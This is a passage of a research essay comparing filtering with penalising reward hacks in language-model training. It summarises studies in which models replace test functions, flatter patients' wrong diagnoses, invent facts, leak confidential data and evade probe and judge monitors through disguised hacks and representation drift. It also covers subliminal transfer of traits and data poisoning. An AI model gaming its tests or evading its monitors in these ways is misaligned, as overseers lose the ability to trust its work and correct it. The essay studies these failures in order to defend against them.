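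A direct test would run RAFT and PPO against the same frozen reward model and have people, or a much stronger reward model, rate fresh answers after each round. The mathematics experiments don't make the outcome obvious. The fall in entropy that stalled RAFT++ might stop a filtered model before it learns to exploit the reward model's worst flaws. But it might also lock the model into exploiting a flaw it found early, because its answers would vary too little for later rounds to select anything better.

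## Dropping bad examples compared with penalising them

A filter can remove an answer from the training data, but it never gives the model a reward to optimise. This is one reason to expect filter-only use to be safer than RLHF. Developers face a similar choice within reinforcement learning when a monitor (a scorer that looks for reward hacking) flags an answer. They can penalise the answer or drop it so that it doesn't affect the update.

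The 2026 forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists both dropping bad answers and penalising them as options. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) The post says that a penalty "seems pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior", but leaves open whether dropping the answers is better or worse.

The post also summarises a thought experiment by Matt MacDermott that makes a good case for dropping. Suppose 90% of a laboratory's ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. The laboratory has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it trains models and throws away those that fail, half the models it keeps will be aligned, compared with 10% of those it trained. If it instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and the test is easy to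 get round, the share of aligned models stays near 10%, because training turns misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass.

Discarding models works here because the test does not influence the next model. Screening during reinforcement learning is different because the updated model generates the next batch.

### What each method reinforces

Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one problem. Four are correct, six are wrong, and six are hacks that pass the tests without solving the problem. A program that passes earns 3.5 points and one that fails earns 0.5. The monitor catches four of the six hacks. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the push on each answer (its reward minus the group's average) is:

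| Answers | No monitor | Screening | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +1.13 | +1.50 | +1.88 |
| 6 wrong | −1.88 | −1.50 | −1.13 |
| 4 hacks that the monitor flags | +1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
| 2 hacks that the monitor misses | +1.13 | +1.50 | +1.88 |

Screening and the penalty both reinforce missed hacks as strongly as correct answers. The penalty rewards evasion more, because the gap between a missed hack and a flagged one is 3 points, compared with 1.5 under screening. But it also does more to reduce hacking overall. The total push towards hacking, summed over all six hacks, is +6.75 without a monitor, +3 with screening and −0.75 with the penalty.

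More generally, let hacks earn a reward $r$, let the monitor catch a share $d$ of them, and let $b$ be the average reward that the algorithm subtracts (which differs between the two methods). The average push on a hack is

$$\text{screening: } (1-d)(r-b)\qquad\qquad \text{penalty } c\text{: } r-dc-b$$

The screening expression is positive as long as hacks get more reward than average and the monitor misses some of them, so screening can slow the reinforcement of hacking but cannot reverse it. A penalty reverses it when $dc$ is larger than $r-b$. Screening still strengthens the reinforcement of correct answers relative to hacks, because a good monitor rarely drops correct answers.

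The methods also treat wrong answers differently. With a penalty, any answer does better if the monitor does not flag it, but with screening this is true only of answers with above-average reward. A wrong answer does worse under screening if it is not flagged, because the algorithm then makes it less likely instead of ignoring it.

When training makes one answer less likely, other answers become more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training only against wrong answers, which spreads their probability over the alternatives according to how likely the model already was to give them. If the monitor misses some hacks, penalising the ones it detects can therefore make the missed ones more likely.

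### Three environments with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO, without written reasoning, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Each of the three environments pays for some behaviour that its designers would not want:

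| Environment | Task | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | Replace the function that tests the program |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient who suggests a diagnosis | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Write a paragraph about a famous person | Invent facts to seem more detailed |

In the medical environment, an answer earns 1 point if it matches a physician's and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Agreeing with the patient is therefore never the best strategy, but the model learns to do it anyway.

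The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The other was a judge model, in most experiments the much larger Qwen3 235B, which rated each answer for signs of reward hacking. Neither monitor had information about the particular loophole. The researchers trained the main coding probe on examples of deception in unrelated tasks and gave the judge only a general description of hacking. On a test set of coding answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks and the judge caught 67%.

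The simplest approach, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program, failed with both monitors. In most runs the model still learned to hack. With the judge as the monitor, it ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and with the probe it ended up slightly worse.

Models got past the judge by presenting hacks as ordinary, well-explained work. To get past the probe, they first used hacks that it already misjudged, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Once hacking was common, the models' activations also changed, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The researchers measured this representation drift by comparing the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. Penalties lowered the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

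Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitors would work. The researchers built artificial monitors by taking perfect labels and flipping some at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

### Screening and penalties in practice

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues compared screening with two kinds of penalty. A thresholded penalty subtracted the same number of points from every flagged answer. A progressive penalty subtracted points in proportion to the monitor's score, so even mildly suspicious answers lost some points.

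Screening with probes completely prevented representation drift, but models still learned to hack through semantic evasion. The rewards may explain both results. Once nearly every answer is a hack that passes the tests, the answers left after screening all earn the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce and changing the activations brings no further gain. With a penalty, a hack that escapes the probe still earns several points more than one that is caught, so models continue to be rewarded for evasion even when nearly every answer is a hack.

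Screening with judges brought no benefit. A judge reads only the text, so changes to the model's activations cannot fool it directly. A hack gets past the judge through the answer's text, and screening reinforces that answer if it earns a high reward.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking. Penalty strength, measured as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that went wrong. Weak penalties that seldom applied did nothing to stop hacking, and the models did not need to evade the monitor, because hacking still increased their reward.

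Stronger penalties also correlated with more representation drift, but much more weakly (magnitude 0.24). At the extreme, with a progressive penalty at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated. In these runs, the model stopped attempting the problems and produced useless output that the probe scored low. On a hard problem where every program fails, the only differences in reward come from the monitor, so a blank answer can get a higher reward than a genuine attempt that the probe wrongly scores as suspicious. Screening avoids this because answers with equal task rewards are neither reinforced nor discouraged.

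Only 12 of the study's 670 runs degenerated, and not all of those involved a monitor. Wong and colleagues counted degenerate runs as failures, and higher-strength set-ups still had fewer failures in total. The results show that a penalty can damage the monitor in ways that screening does not, but they do not show that penalties are worse than screening at preventing hacking.

This damage occurred even in a run where the model never learned to hack. The researchers penalised the model using a probe with a low threshold, which at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. The model's activations then drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, and the probe's detection rate on a separate set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%. The run would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the model's answers, although the probe had become much less useful for spotting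 later hacks.

Checking the result with a different judge may not solve the problem either. In three runs with penalties from Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The models seem to have found weaknesses that the judges share, so evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training is only a partly independent check.

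### Combining screening with a stricter monitor

The researchers then applied these lessons in the medical and biography environments. For probes, they switched to screening, lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more answers, and replaced some hard questions with easier ones, which gave the model more correct answers to learn from.

In the medical environment, the new threshold caught 75% of hacks on a test set, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of innocent answers. Even so, the combination lowered hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. Screening can work despite many false alarms because each one only removes a training example, whereas a penalty would discourage the innocent answer.

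It worked much less well for biographies, where the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Removing screening from this combination slightly improved the result. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, so the rest could still be reinforced. A penalty from a more capable judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking by 86.2 points. Wong and colleagues recommend screening for probes but do not extend the recommendation to judges. They also say that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

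### Screening with perfect labels

Screening can fail even when the monitor makes no mistakes. In the coding environment, the researchers used the true labels to remove every reward hack from training, but hacking still emerged in four of ten seeds.

The cause was the definition of a hack. A program counted as one only if it replaced the testing function, passed its own replacement and did not solve the problem. Screening therefore kept programs that replaced the testing function and also solved the problem, and these earned the full reward. Training on them reinforced the habit of replacing the tests as well as the correct solutions. On problems the model couldn't solve, the same habit produced hacks. Screening removed those hacks but didn't make them less likely, while other examples kept strengthening the habit. Programs that tried to replace the tests but failed their own version also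 stayed in the training data.

A penalty on the same labels would at least have discouraged the habit whenever it led to a hack. Screening would need a wider definition of a hack that includes any attempt to replace the testing function. This is one reason Wong and colleagues later combined screening with monitors that flag many innocent answers, since such monitors are likely to catch attempted hacks too.

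The group had tested an earlier version of the coding environment in 2025, with fewer seeds and shorter training. Some of its results look quite different:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and training steps | 3 seeds, 200 steps | 10 seeds, 400 steps |
| Screening with perfect labels | 0.9% hacks after training | Hacking broke out in 4 seeds |
| Penalty from a probe | No hacks after training | Most runs hacked |
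| Screening with a probe | 1 of 3 runs hacked | No drift, but some hacking |
| Screening with a judge | 2 of 3 runs hacked | No benefit over penalties |

The earlier and later results for perfect labels are compatible. If hacking emerges in 40% of seeds, the chance that three seeds all avoid it is about one in five. The earlier runs also stopped after half as many steps, and the researchers had already noticed hacking gradually increasing, for the same reason as in the later study.

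The disagreement about probes is more serious, because the earlier results favoured penalties and the later paper recommends screening. Differences in the probes' training data probably explain much of it. The 2025 probe was trained on answers from models that had exploited loophole environments, including this one, while the main 2026 probe was trained on unrelated deception. When the researchers trained a 2026 probe on hacks from the coding environment itself, penalties suppressed hacking again. But in seeds that had not supplied the probe's training data, the activations still drifted, by an average of 0.32. The 2025 study did not measure drift in this way, so its penalties may have caused similar drift even though they suppressed hacking.

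The smaller study compares the methods' effects on performance more clearly. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Penalising innocent programs discourages good code, whereas screening them out only reduces the amount of data. However, four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacks, compared with one penalty run. With perfect labels, both methods produced models that were better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole, so neither method necessarily reduces performance.

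Heavy screening can also leave so few answers that the hacks it misses have a large influence on each update. This happened in one 2025 run, where the probe eventually removed more than half of the answers. A laboratory that uses screening should therefore watch the acceptance rate during training, since a sharp fall may be the first sign that hacking is spreading.

### When the monitor misses a whole kind of hack

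The experiments with random errors suggest that a penalty can work well if the monitor has no blind spot. Two studies of the same arithmetic environment support this. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns a solution along with the test code, which the model can alter.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes penalties that rely on knowing the true reward or whether an answer was a hack. These penalties suppressed hacking while true performance kept improving. Hacking also fell on other programming problems as the penalty grew, from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

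Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, set the monitor to catch every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other hack. Penalties completely removed that hack from a Qwen3-8B model. A different hack rose from 1.6% of problems before reinforcement learning to about 26%, but a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty did not change the pattern.

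Ward and colleagues report that dropping flagged answers doesn't reliably solve this problem either, as the formula for screening would suggest. They instead keep flagged answers but limit which parameters those answers can change. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Training on ordinary answers updates both sets, while training on flagged answers updates only one, which they delete after training. They also train the other set separately in an environment without hacks.

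Before the deletion, the model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of problems. Afterwards, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Ward and colleagues argue that the method does not favour answers that exploit the monitor's weaknesses, because the monitor never changes the reward. The detectable hack remained an easy way to earn reward during training, which may be why the undetectable ones never became common. Screening also leaves rewards unchanged, but the model is not updated on detected hacks, and there are no separate parameters to delete.

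### Admitting experience or maximising a frozen score

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, came closer to testing the distinction between a filter and a target. They used a learned reward model to decide which experiences an agent could learn from, then compared this with training an agent to maximise a frozen reward model. Their experiments used four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a flaw in its rewards, rather than language models.

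Such an agent stores its experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, modification-considering value learning (MCVL) makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and the other without it. It then scores how each copy would behave, using the agent's current reward model and its current estimate of future rewards. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience.

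This gate selects experiences by what the agent would learn from them, whereas an ordinary filter considers only the experiences themselves. Opryshko and colleagues also tried discarding every experience whose reward was far from the reward model's prediction. That rule removed useful but unexpected experiences along with the hacks, so the agent never reached the best policy.

They proved a limit on how much harm an accepted experience can do. If the estimated return of each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, then the copy trained with the experience has a true return at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than the copy trained without it. The worst case occurs when the estimate is $\varepsilon$ too high for the first copy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the second. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time, and it is weak if the reward model is badly wrong.

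MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. The agent that maximised a frozen reward model, with no gate, matched the true-reward agent in five. In another task, Absent Supervisor, its true performance in nine of ten seeds was below that of the worst agent trained on the true reward. The shortest route in this grid world crosses a forbidden square, which brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present. The reward model had been trained with the supervisor always present, and it did not reliably penalise the crossing when the supervisor was absent.

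One of ten runs with a simulated walking robot was a classic case of overoptimising a frozen reward model. The agent found errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any return it could achieve while its true performance collapsed. None of the other nine runs failed this severely, so the average true performance hardly changed.

These results give some support to using a reward model as a gate, but the methods compared differ in more than the reward model's role. With MCVL, the agent still trains on the observed rewards of the experiences it keeps. The reward model also keeps learning from those experiences and is frozen only while it scores the two copies. The remaining task, in which an agent waters tomatoes, was not a fair comparison because the gate also had a more accurate model of the world.

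Opryshko and colleagues directly compared dropping with penalising in one grid world. Their method worked less well when they kept rejected experiences and replaced the rewards with punishments. The punishments stopped the copies from learning the bad behaviour, so the gate could no longer predict what a similar experience would lead to. This problem affects a gate that works by forecasting, but it would not apply to a reward model that scores finished answers.

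MCVL also needs an initial set of experiences without hacks. Without that set, it hacked as much as an ordinary agent. The researchers could collect such data in these tasks by removing the loophole or having the robots move at random. It may be harder to collect language-model answers that are known to be free of hacks. The gate also would not help if the reward model already rewarded the bad behaviour.

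### What carries over to a fixed dataset

In all the screening experiments, the model is still optimised against another reward, so hacks that the monitor misses can become more common. One round of filter-only training doesn't reinforce them in this way. Suppose a lab took the 16 programs from the earlier example and used only those that passed both the tests and the monitor for SFT. Six programs would remain, and two of them would be hacks. A model that learned this distribution exactly would hack a third of the time, and further training on the same programs would not raise that share.

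The screening results therefore probably overstate the danger of a few missed hacks in a fixed dataset. The representation drift that penalties cause also seems unlikely with a fixed dataset, because the scores do not change as the model trains. If the laboratory filters again after each round, the scores do respond to changes in the model, and the experiments become more informative.

In other ways they may understate the risk. A monitor tuned to flag 5% of innocent answers removes only the most suspicious answers, whereas best-of-20 selection removes 95% of all candidates. Such selection favours answers that the reward model overrates, even if the language model never adapts to the reward model. The failure with perfect labels doesn't depend on adaptation either, since SFT on a correct program that also replaces its tests would teach the model both to write correct programs and to replace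 tests.

Two papers come closer to filter-only use. *Countdown-Code* describes removing hacks from an SFT set before reinforcement learning, which kept hacking near zero throughout the later training. This required reliable labels, but only once and for a fixed set of examples. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector that removes hacked answers before rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In its mathematics environment, a loophole reduced true accuracy from 48.4% to 5.7% when nothing prevented hacking. Filtering reduced hacking and improved true performance, though the candidate answers came from reinforcement learning that the researchers stopped before hacking became dominant.

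## What can remain in data that passed the filter

After filtering, the medical laboratory has 10,000 answers that its reward model approved. It might make three claims about them:

- Every answer scored well.
- Every answer is good.
- A model trained on these answers will behave well.

Filtering shows only that the reward model scored the answers highly. Some may be bad answers that it overrated. Even if all of them are good, a model trained on them can learn things that can't be seen in any single answer.

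### Counting the hacks that get through

Suppose 10% of a model's candidate programs are hacks, and a filter catches 90% of the hacks but also discards 5% of the clean programs. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 100 hacks and 855 of the 900 clean programs pass the filter, so 1.2% of the 865 programs kept are hacks.

In general, if a share $h$ of the candidates are hacks, the filter catches a share $d$ of them, and it discards a share $f$ of the clean candidates, then the share of hacks in the kept set is

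$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

With $f$ fixed at 5%, this gives:

| Hacks among candidates | Filter catches 50% | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4.3% | 0.4% |

Catching 90% of hacks is optimistic for a scorer that has no information about the loophole. Wong and colleagues' judge model caught 67% of the hacks in their coding test set. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, 3.7% of the kept data would be hacks.

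Discarding more programs doesn't necessarily help. If a filter still catches 90% of the hacks but also discards half of the clean programs, hacks make up 2.2% of what remains. Reading the rejected programs can also give false confidence in the filter. In the original example, two thirds of the 135 rejects are hacks, so the filter appears to be working, but the rejects don't show how many hacks it missed.

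In the worst case, the filter relies on the same test that the hacks exploit. It then removes honest failures but no hacks, which slightly raises the share of hacks in the data.

### What 1.2% did in Countdown-Code

This happened in *Countdown-Code*, whose arithmetic puzzles come with a test that the model can rewrite. The model can also cheat by changing a puzzle's numbers or target so that a simple expression solves it. The environment suits this kind of study because a short program can check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

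OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. It occasionally cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a correct expression. The researchers followed common practice and kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were hacks.

The researchers first trained eight open models with GRPO and no SFT, rewarding them for passing the test and for correct formatting. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the filtered examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six started this second run with hacking rates close to zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B never started hacking, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

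The clean-filter experiment shows that the 190 examples were responsible, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed them before SFT and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model truly solved about 78% of the puzzles. That was the best result of any countermeasure they tried.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct probably attempted this hack too rarely for training to reinforce it, until SFT made it slightly more common. The form of its hacks supports this explanation. After SFT and reinforcement learning, it almost always cheated by overriding the test, as o4-mini had, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without SFT, always cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach.

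The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The researchers also built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and tested three small models. Hacking usually started later and levelled off lower with 5% than with the larger shares, but in Llama-3.2-3B it eventually reached about 80% with all three shares. The 5% set contained 100 hacks and the full dataset contained 190, yet the same model's hacking had stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset. A laboratory therefore can't judge whether a few hundred bad examples are dangerous without knowing how much clean data surrounds them.

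The cheating also spread to ordinary programming. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to the HumanEval benchmark that passed the visible tests, a monitor flagged 3% as cheating before any of this training and 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning. The flagged solutions typically hard-coded the expected outputs, which was a different trick from the one in the training data.

These are open, single-step hacks in one small environment, and the filter was a faulty test rather than a learned reward model. The result also concerns filtered SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and a lab that stopped after SFT would have seen very little hacking on the puzzles. But many labs go on to reinforcement learning, and they often use a filtered dataset to prepare for it.

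### Honest answers that increased hacking

Removing every hack from the data doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) made a model hack more by training it only on answers that did not hack.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack. To generate the training data, they added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

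For each problem, they sampled ten answers and picked one at random from those that were not hacks. This gave them 146 answers, each with reasoning followed by an honest program. They then deleted the system prompt, so that each answer appeared to respond to the plain problem, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Keeping the system prompt in the training data reduced hacking, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Deleting the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on a set made up entirely of hacks. As a reader of the post pointed out, that comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model trained on hacks still had the system prompt in its training data and may have learned to hack mainly when told to.

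#### Were the labels really perfect?

Some hacks may have slipped through the filter, because a language model did the original labelling and such judges make mistakes. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to check a large part of it by hand. Azarbal also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test" and looked more closely at those answers. This turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and Azarbal removed them.

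Two or three hacks would be between 1% and 2% of the set, about the same share as in *Countdown-Code*, so the manual check was worth doing. Better evidence comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between an honest program and a hack. Its choice was clear without a judge, and the effect still appeared.

#### Learning the reasoning

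Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning is largely responsible. Although no program gamed the tests, half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In one passage, the model considered adding an exception to satisfy the wrong test, then decided to write the correct logic first. The final program was fine, but training on the whole answer also taught the model to consider such exceptions.

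A made-up example shows how this could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose that with a plain prompt, the model sets out to pass the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those, so its hacking rate is 5%. With the encouraging prompt, it sets out to pass them in 50% of its answers and hacks in 28% of all answers. The filter removes the hacks and keeps the other 72%. The answers in which the model set out to pass the tests but wrote an honest program are 22% of the original set and 31% of the kept set. If the model learns to state that intention 31% of the time but still acts on it half the time, its hacking rate triples to about 15%. If it learned equally well to follow the intention with an honest program, the rate would fall to zero.

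The same reasoning predicts that this data should reduce hacking in a model that already hacks a lot. If a model sets out to pass the tests in 60% of its answers and hacks in 30%, its hacking rate would fall to the same 15%. This fits the results from other OpenAI models that the researchers trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, however, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

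#### Which problems survived

Another reader suggested that the choice of problems might be the cause. If filtering removes the problems where hacking is easy, hacking may hardly make sense on the rest. On those problems, talking about a hack without carrying it out may be about the most hack-like thing a model can do, so training on such answers would still push it towards hacking. The reader predicted that keeping one honest answer per problem would probably cut the effect on other models by at least half.

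Azarbal replied that they had already done this, since they chose from ten attempts at each problem. Even if the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts is honest. This makes the explanation less likely, though problems with even higher hacking rates would often have dropped out.

Nobody has yet run the most informative test, which would be to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The researchers found the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they say it is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today.

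The result is partly reassuring for an ordinary filter, because filtering reduced hacking when the same prompts were used for sampling and training. The danger came from sampling with one prompt and training with another. Developers sometimes do this so that a model learns to behave as though it always had a helpful prompt. An answer can then pass every check in the filter and still show habits that came from instructions in the sampling prompt that are missing from the training prompt.

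### Harmful steps removed from agent records

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, reports a similar result without any written reasoning in the data. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of software agents carrying out tasks, including some harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process or opening files without permission. Gemini then made a second version with the harmful actions removed. It also wrote a third set in which the agents behaved well from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and tested how often the resulting models leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace:

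| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Agents that behaved well from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the instructions to write harmful behaviour had affected the whole record, including steps that look innocent on their own. But more than half of the increase also occurred with records that were harmless from the start, so the harmful instructions account for only about nine of the twenty percentage points. The leaking rate also depended on the writer. It was 11.0% instead of 15.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmless records.

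This filter removed steps from records and kept the rest. A filter that scored whole records would have dropped any that contained a harmful action, and might have done better. The leaking test also used a single prompt, and Dixit notes that results can depend heavily on the prompt.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments described so far, a careful reader might find some trace of the problem in the data. Subliminal learning transfers a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A language model (the teacher) is told in its system prompt that it loves owls, and then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second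 model (the student) starts from the same base model and is trained on the lists with ordinary SFT, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers owls.

The filter works correctly and every list is harmless, but the pattern across the dataset differs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In the larger OLMo-1B models they passed on only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so frequencies are only part of the explanation. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect these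 frequencies.

#### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation, as Tang and colleagues summarise it, is that if two models start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its parameters in a similar direction, whatever those outputs are about. The imitating model can then pick up other traits as well.

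Later tests mostly support this condition, but there are exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between different models when they compared many students with control students trained on neutral lists. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo was similarly rare and weak.

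When a laboratory trains a model on its own filtered answers, in a single round and with the same prompts, the model that generated the answers has no hidden trait that the model being trained lacks. The risk arises when the two models share a base but the one generating the answers has since changed. In DeepSeek-R1's pipeline, for example, a model that had been through reinforcement learning generated answers that were used to train the original base model. Any unwanted trait the first model had acquired could in principle pass to the second, even if every answer was correct.

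#### How fragile is it?

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters instead of changing all of them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

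Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They found that smaller add-ons need a higher learning rate, and that with this adjustment the smallest ones transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained. More distinct examples strengthened the effect, and training all the parameters required far more data to produce it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, so it would be unwise to treat full fine-tuning as a safeguard, especially for datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples.

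Filtered data can transmit more than harmless preferences such as a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. Fine-tuning a student on 11,000 of the remaining answers raised its letter-counting score from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a variant that trained only part of the network. Answers from a teacher without the letter-counting training brought no improvement.

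They also made a teacher cheat at chess by altering its activations, then trained students on number lists it wrote. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers not made to cheat. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, not just from the text, which gave them much more information than a filtered dataset does. In another of their experiments, where the task was to predict a small neural network's outputs, students trained on the text alone learned the answer format but not the skill. The letter-counting result is therefore more relevant to filtered SFT.

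#### Selection as the source

Feng and colleagues also discuss two related effects that are more relevant to filtering. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and a judge model given a description of the preference removes any answer that hints at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family. Later work found that people and judge models can often detect faint traces of the preference in those answers, so a better filter might prevent some of the transfer.

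In logit-linear selection, researchers take an existing set of preference pairs and keep those whose preferred answer becomes relatively more likely when a model has a certain trait. Training on the selected pairs can then give another model that trait. The filter introduces the bias even though the people who wrote the examples had no such preference, so checking where the examples came from is not enough to rule it out. The selection was deliberate and the training used DPO, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would pass on its preferences in the same way.

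Adding clean data is not a reliable remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can give a model a hidden backdoor when diluted with clean data.

### Checking a filtered dataset

#### A second scorer

Running the same frozen filter again would remove nothing, so a second check needs a different scorer. Suppose this scorer also catches 90% of hacks and discards 5% of clean programs. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first scorer's, one of the ten hacks in the earlier example remains, or 0.1% of the kept set. If the second scorer misses half of those ten hacks because it shares a weakness with the first, between five and six remain, or 0.7%.

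Two reward models trained on the same comparisons, or two judges from the same company, are likely to share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge also made three others less accurate. A different kind of check is usually more informative than another similar model. In *Countdown-Code*, checking the expression against the original puzzle caught every hack that had passed the editable test.

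#### A human audit

People can estimate how many bad examples remain by reading a random sample of the kept data, but a small sample can miss rare ones. If 1.2% of the data are hacks, a laboratory needs to read 249 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 311 if its readers recognise only four in five hacks.

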